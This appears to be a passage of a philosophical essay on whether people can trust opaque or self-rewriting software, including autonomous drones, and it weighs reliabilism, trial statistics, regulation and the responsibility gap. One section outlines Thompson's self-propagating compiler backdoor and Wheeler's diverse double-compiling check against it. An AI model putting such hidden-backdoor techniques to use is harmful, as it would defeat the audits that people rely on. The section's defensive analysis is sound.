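A hash identifies machine code, but people usually read source code, which a compiler translates into machine code. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Programmers have to keep details that vary between compilations, such as the time, from affecting the file. Independent groups can then confirm that a released program came from the published source, as long as they trust the compiler.

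| Tool | What it can establish | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Which version was running at each step | The first program, the rule and the recorded inputs |
| Chained hashes | That the log is the same as when the system wrote it | The hash function, the saved hash, and the part of the system that wrote the log |
| Attestation | Which code the machine loaded | The chip and its manufacturer |
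| Reproducible builds | That a program came from certain source code | The compiler and other build tools |

### Thompson's compiler

In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how trust in a compiler can be misplaced. (He is not the Thompson who evolved circuits.) As Cohen describes the idea, an altered compiler detects when it is compiling Unix's login program and adds a hidden way for its author to log in. It also makes the same alteration to new versions of the compiler when it compiles them. The source code of both programs can then look normal. Reproducible builds wouldn't reveal the problem, because everyone who used the altered compiler would get the same altered file.

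Cohen suggests writing a new login program and a new compiler that are so different from the originals that the altered compiler won't recognise them. Cohen's theorem helps the defenders, because it means no compiler can recognise every program that does the same job as the login program.

David A. Wheeler later developed a more systematic check. Testers compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler really came from that source and its builds are reproducible, the final file should match the suspect compiler exactly. Any difference needs an explanation. The check misses an alteration only if the unrelated compiler contains a matching one, which is much less likely than an alteration in one compiler.

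Thompson's argument applies just as much to software that never changes. Someone who trusts no compiler or chip can't be certain what any computer is running, so this doubt gives no special reason to call self-rewriting software opaque.

### The premises the argument needs

Wood and Rebera's argument works for a particular system if at least one of these premises is true of it:

- **Unrecorded causes:** Nobody saved the versions, some of the inputs or random choices that shaped them are also missing, and the surviving evidence fits more than one history.
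- **Lost contact:** The system kept a record, but the record never came back.
- **An untrusted log:** People have a record but no good reason to believe it, perhaps because the system could rewrite the software that produced it.

Wood and Rebera mention weapons that operate beyond the range of their operators' connection. Nobody can stop a mistaken attack by such a weapon, but the lack of a connection doesn't by itself prevent people from finding out later what code was running. Investigators regularly learn what happened on an aircraft from a flight recorder that stored its data on board. Engineers can likewise identify the version that fired if a drone lands with a trustworthy record of its versions, though they may never know if the drone sinks in the ocean with the only copy.

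None of these premises follows from a system being allowed to rewrite itself. They can also be true of software that doesn't rewrite itself, as with the AI agent that wrote a script, ran it once and deleted it. Self-rewriting makes good records more important because there is more to record, and designers have to arrange for them before the system goes into use. If they don't, even someone with unlimited intelligence may never be able to find out what code was running.

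Even with good records, people may struggle to understand what they recover. An engineer who reconstructs a spam filter's exact weights for a certain Tuesday may find that frozen network as hard to interpret as any other.

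## Relying on a system nobody understands

People rely on many things that nobody understands. Before 1971, doctors prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked, and they had good reason to, because they had seen it work. People can trust an opaque computer system for the same reason, if its past performance is evidence about the system they will use next.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek think scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results even if nobody can follow its steps. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make another tomorrow. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a belief about a simulation's results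 is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation.

Goldman didn't require believers to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect scientists to have reasons for thinking so, and describe four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation:** Scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness:** Different models give the same result. For example, researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy with one model that tracked individual people and another that tracked whole local populations. The two agreed closely on when infections would peak, though the second had 5–10% more of the population affected.
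- **Track record:** Similar methods have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** Specialists judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

Each source needs support of its own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. But people who rely on explanations have a similar problem. In *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán points out that people who use a second program to explain the first one's output need a reason to trust the second program too. For example, a program can produce a heat map of the parts of a photograph that led a network to call it a husky. But a heat map for the absurd answer "flute" can highlight the same parts, so the map alone is little reason to believe the right answer.

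### Accuracy for the wrong reasons

A good test score may not be enough to make a system reliable. Durán discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Durán still considers it unreliable, because nothing in its design or in criminology connects facial features with crime. Durán's later work therefore groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance (the only kind the face classifier had), sound use of scientific concepts, and scrutiny by scientists and the public.

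This verdict seems right, but a reliabilist has to explain why a system that is usually right isn't reliable. The best answer is that the network would probably be less accurate on other sets of photographs. For instance, if the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources, the network could have done well by detecting the source.

Humphreys also objected that one terrible error can undermine trust in a system even if it hardly changes the average. A face-recognition program with an excellent record might place an innocent person at the scene of a murder. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that had worked well on Ariane 4. One of them stored the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit whole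 number, which cannot exceed 32,767, and Ariane 5's value was too large.

Durán replies that such errors show that some evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In this case, nobody had properly checked the old software against the new rocket's flight path. Durán proposes running the system again under similar conditions to find out whether an error was bad luck, since an error that recurs is probably systematic.

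The reply explains what went wrong after the fact, but to prevent the accident, the engineers would have had to know that the software contained a limit on horizontal velocity. Alvarado (2024) argues similarly in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that people must consider a system's internal features to judge its reliability. Durán's rerun test also requires the same program, so if a system has rewritten itself since the error, engineers can repeat the run only if someone kept the old version.

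Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that reliability depends on users as well as machines. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so in a laboratory contaminated by a gas it could badly mislead an officer who doesn't know this, though an officer who does could use it safely.

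Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the harm an error could do. Most users can't judge this, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need to see the main design choices and the problems that developers expect, so some transparency is still necessary.

### London's argument about medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they can't explain the most accurate diagnostic system. Some critics want every recommendation to rest on known causes of disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) replies that medicine often lacks such knowledge. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy.

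Medical history strongly supports this. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The reasoning was plausible because patients with these irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. But in a trial of two such drugs, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The reasoning had made a dangerous treatment look safe until researchers tested it.

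*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that designers have a practical reason to build interpretable systems, because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate ones they can't interpret. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If they follow a 95% accurate black box in 60% of cases, chosen at random, and use their own judgment in the rest, they will be right 89% of the time. If they instead follow a 92% accurate interpretable system in 95% of cases, they will be right 91.4% of the time. The less accurate system gives better results because doctors use it more. But this advantage depends on how doctors behave, and they might learn to follow the black box once they had seen its results.

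A more basic limit on London's argument is that someone has to choose the tests. Someone who discovered that a mole classifier relied on doctors' ink marks, for example, would know to test it on photographs without them. Partial understanding can therefore make a test much more informative, even if it doesn't explain each answer.

Accuracy also can't provide everything people want from an explanation. Müller thinks worries about opacity come largely from the practice of justifying decisions. A person whose credit application fails wants to know whether the bank had a fair reason. The bank's evidence that its system is right about 98% of applicants doesn't show whether it had one.

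### What 3,000 trials can show

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If a system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. A higher failure rate makes that chance smaller. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, people can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

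This calculation doesn't require anyone to understand the system, but the trials must be representative of its future use. Thompson's evolved circuit made errors outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, so no number of trials at room temperature would have shown whether it worked in the heat.

An attacker can also look for the rare cases that random trials miss. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit number that isn't prime but passes the prime test from an earlier section with every prime base below 307. Random trials would almost certainly never find this number, but an attacker could supply it to a program that always used the same small bases.

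Now suppose the system rewrote itself after every 30 trials. The 3,000 trials then cover 100 versions, with only 30 trials each. A version that fails one time in ten would still get through 30 trials about 4% of the time, so 30 trials without a failure show only that a version's failure rate is probably below about 1 in 10. The full record shows that the average failure rate of the 100 versions was probably below 1 in 1,000, but anyone using the system relies on a single version, and the next version has had no trials.

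The old trials are evidence about the next version only if something relevant has stayed the same, such as the way the system produces new versions. Suppose each version is a random draw from an unchanging process. In the worst case, every version is either perfect or completely broken, so one trial reveals which, and the other 29 trials of that version add nothing. If none of 100 versions is broken, we can say with 95% confidence that the process produces fewer than about 3 broken versions in 100. The next version therefore has up to a 3% chance of failing the first time someone uses it, about 30 times the limit for a frozen system with the same record. Even this is optimistic, because each version of a self-rewriting system usually builds on the last, and faults can accumulate.

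It is better to keep a proof or a single component fixed. If a proof covers every version, as Myreen's does for a compiler, engineers can rely on a new version before trying it. A drone could have a fixed component that blocks any shot outside a permitted area, and that component's record would still apply after the rest of the software changed. But only trials in which the drone tried to shoot outside the area count as tests of the component. If earlier versions never tried, the record shows little about whether the component works.

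Engineers could also run every new version through the same 3,000 trials before using it. This may take only minutes in a simulator. But the simulator has to be realistic, and the rewriting process must not be able to tailor new versions to the test.

A track record can thus support relying on a frozen system even if people don't know the mathematics or natural laws behind it, or can't interpret its layers. Unknown mathematics and unreadable layers don't change the program between uses. Unknown physics may be riskier, because a device can wear out or react to conditions that nobody thought to test. Self-rewriting software can replace the program that people tested, so its track record may no longer apply.

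### Rules for systems that change

Regulators have to decide when a changed system needs a new assessment. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, covers both manual and automatic updates and recommends that the changes keep the device within its original intended use.

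For example, a plan might let a company retrain a mole classifier on new photographs if each new version detects at least 95% of the cancers in a set of images it has never seen. The weights change, but the purpose, the test and the pass mark stay the same. The protection this gives depends on the size of the test. If the test included only 30 cancers, the FDA would have approved a process that could easily let through a version that misses one in ten.

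The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

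The Act originally scheduled most of these rules to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the drone.

The US Department of Defense has its own rules for such weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change to the system requires new verification and testing. Testers must examine any new operating state and check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features.

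This is hard to reconcile with a drone that rewrites its target-recognition code in flight, because nobody could test the new code before the drone used it. The department could instead test the rewriting rule and a fixed set of limits on what it may change, as the FDA does with its plans. That would be reasonable for small adjustments, such as adapting to poor light, but much less reasonable if the drone could write arbitrary new code.

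### Wood and Rebera's proposal

Even with tests and rules, a commander must still decide whether to use a particular system on a particular day. Wood and Rebera think this decision calls for practical judgment, which they connect with Aristotle's idea of a virtuous person who sees what a situation requires without working it out from rules. They present judgment as an addition to technical safeguards and rules.

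A common safeguard is to have a person approve each step or supervise the system. Wood and Rebera doubt this is enough, because the person may not understand the system, may defer to it too readily, or may be too slow to intervene. They also think people notice things no designer could list in advance. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, but a person might hesitate on seeing that the soldier is bathing.

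People can apply the same sensitivity to the machine. Wood had already argued that soldiers need to predict when a weapon will fail more than they need to know why, and had compared working with AI to working with combat animals. A good handler can tell from subtle cues what an animal is about to do. Wood and Rebera similarly want operators to get to know a system, including the signs that it is nearing the limits of its abilities.

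They also describe judgment as a limited resource. Fatigue and stress use it up, rest restores it, and experienced commanders need less of it for the same decision. Their default is not to deploy an opaque system, but they think commanders should consider it when they expect to run out of judgment without it before making the decisions that matter, and cannot hand the work to other people or to a system they understand.

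In Wood and Rebera's example, an enemy is massing forces but hasn't attacked. The commander can cope for now, but couldn't if a second front opened or sabotage began behind the lines. One option is to use an opaque system for the narrow task of intercepting incoming missiles, and human judgment for everything else. Commanders who know little about a system should restrict more tightly where and when it operates, or not use it at all. Superiors should take the choice away from commanders who can't judge their own limits.

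Wood and Rebera think this default would also help people keep their skills, because they would delegate less often. They imagine a meter that runs from 100, for full capacity, to 0. Commanders who have delegated tasks should end the day close to 0; otherwise, they have delegated too much.

That seems a poor target, because a commander who plans to finish near 0 has nothing left to handle a surprise. It also conflicts with a more sensible exception Wood and Rebera make elsewhere for opaque systems that clearly improve outcomes. If a system intercepts missiles better than a rested commander could, the commander should use it even when they have plenty of judgment to spare. London's argument supports the same conclusion.

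### Getting to know a system that changes

The comparison with animals works best for a system that doesn't change. A handler who has spent a year with a dog can rely on that experience because the dog's temperament changes slowly. Some of the experience carries over to the next dog, since dogs show fear and tiredness in similar ways. Two versions of a program may not have such similarities, so experience with one may not carry over to the other.

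Suppose an operator notices that a drone circles twice before it misidentifies a vehicle. The drone then rewrites its software, and afterward it circles twice only to save fuel, while its mistakes come without warning. The operator's intuition is now worse than none, because it makes the operator confident at the wrong moments. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop trustworthy intuitions only where there are stable patterns and enough practice and feedback to learn them. A system that changes faster than its operator can learn doesn't meet these conditions.

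Wood and Rebera note a related problem, which is that developers may replace a model before anyone can finish reviewing it. Such quick replacement could also leave people too little time to become familiar with the model. This affects even systems that never rewrite themselves, if developers update them every few weeks.

Operators might still learn how a system tends to change, if the changes follow a stable pattern and operators have a way to notice them. It would help if the software changed only between missions, reported to the operator what had changed, and went through supervised use before anyone relied on it. Without such measures, following Wood and Rebera's default of not deploying the system is much better than trusting intuition.

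### The responsibility gap

If an opaque system causes harm, it may be unclear who is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it, which requires that they can predict it well enough. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

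Wood and Rebera answer that responsibility "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated", since machines can take over people's tasks but not their responsibility. This is more an assertion than an argument, because Matthias would ask who holds the responsibility after it is redistributed.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp give a fuller reply in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They think that some harm is nobody's fault, as with other accidents, and that this doesn't leave a gap in responsibility. When someone is at fault, the blame is indirect and falls on those who designed, built or regulated a machine that was more dangerous than it should have been.

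This reply is convincing in most cases because people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A commander who sends out a drone that rewrites itself every 30 flights can know that its current version has hardly been tested, and can be responsible for taking that risk, even without knowing which mistake the drone will make.

Self-rewriting can still make it harder to divide the blame. If a drone attacks a bus, investigators will want to know whether the fault was in the manufacturer's original code, a later rewrite, or the commander's decision to use the drone there. Without a trustworthy record of the software's versions, they may never find out. The people who chose to use the drone without such a record would be responsible for that uncertainty.
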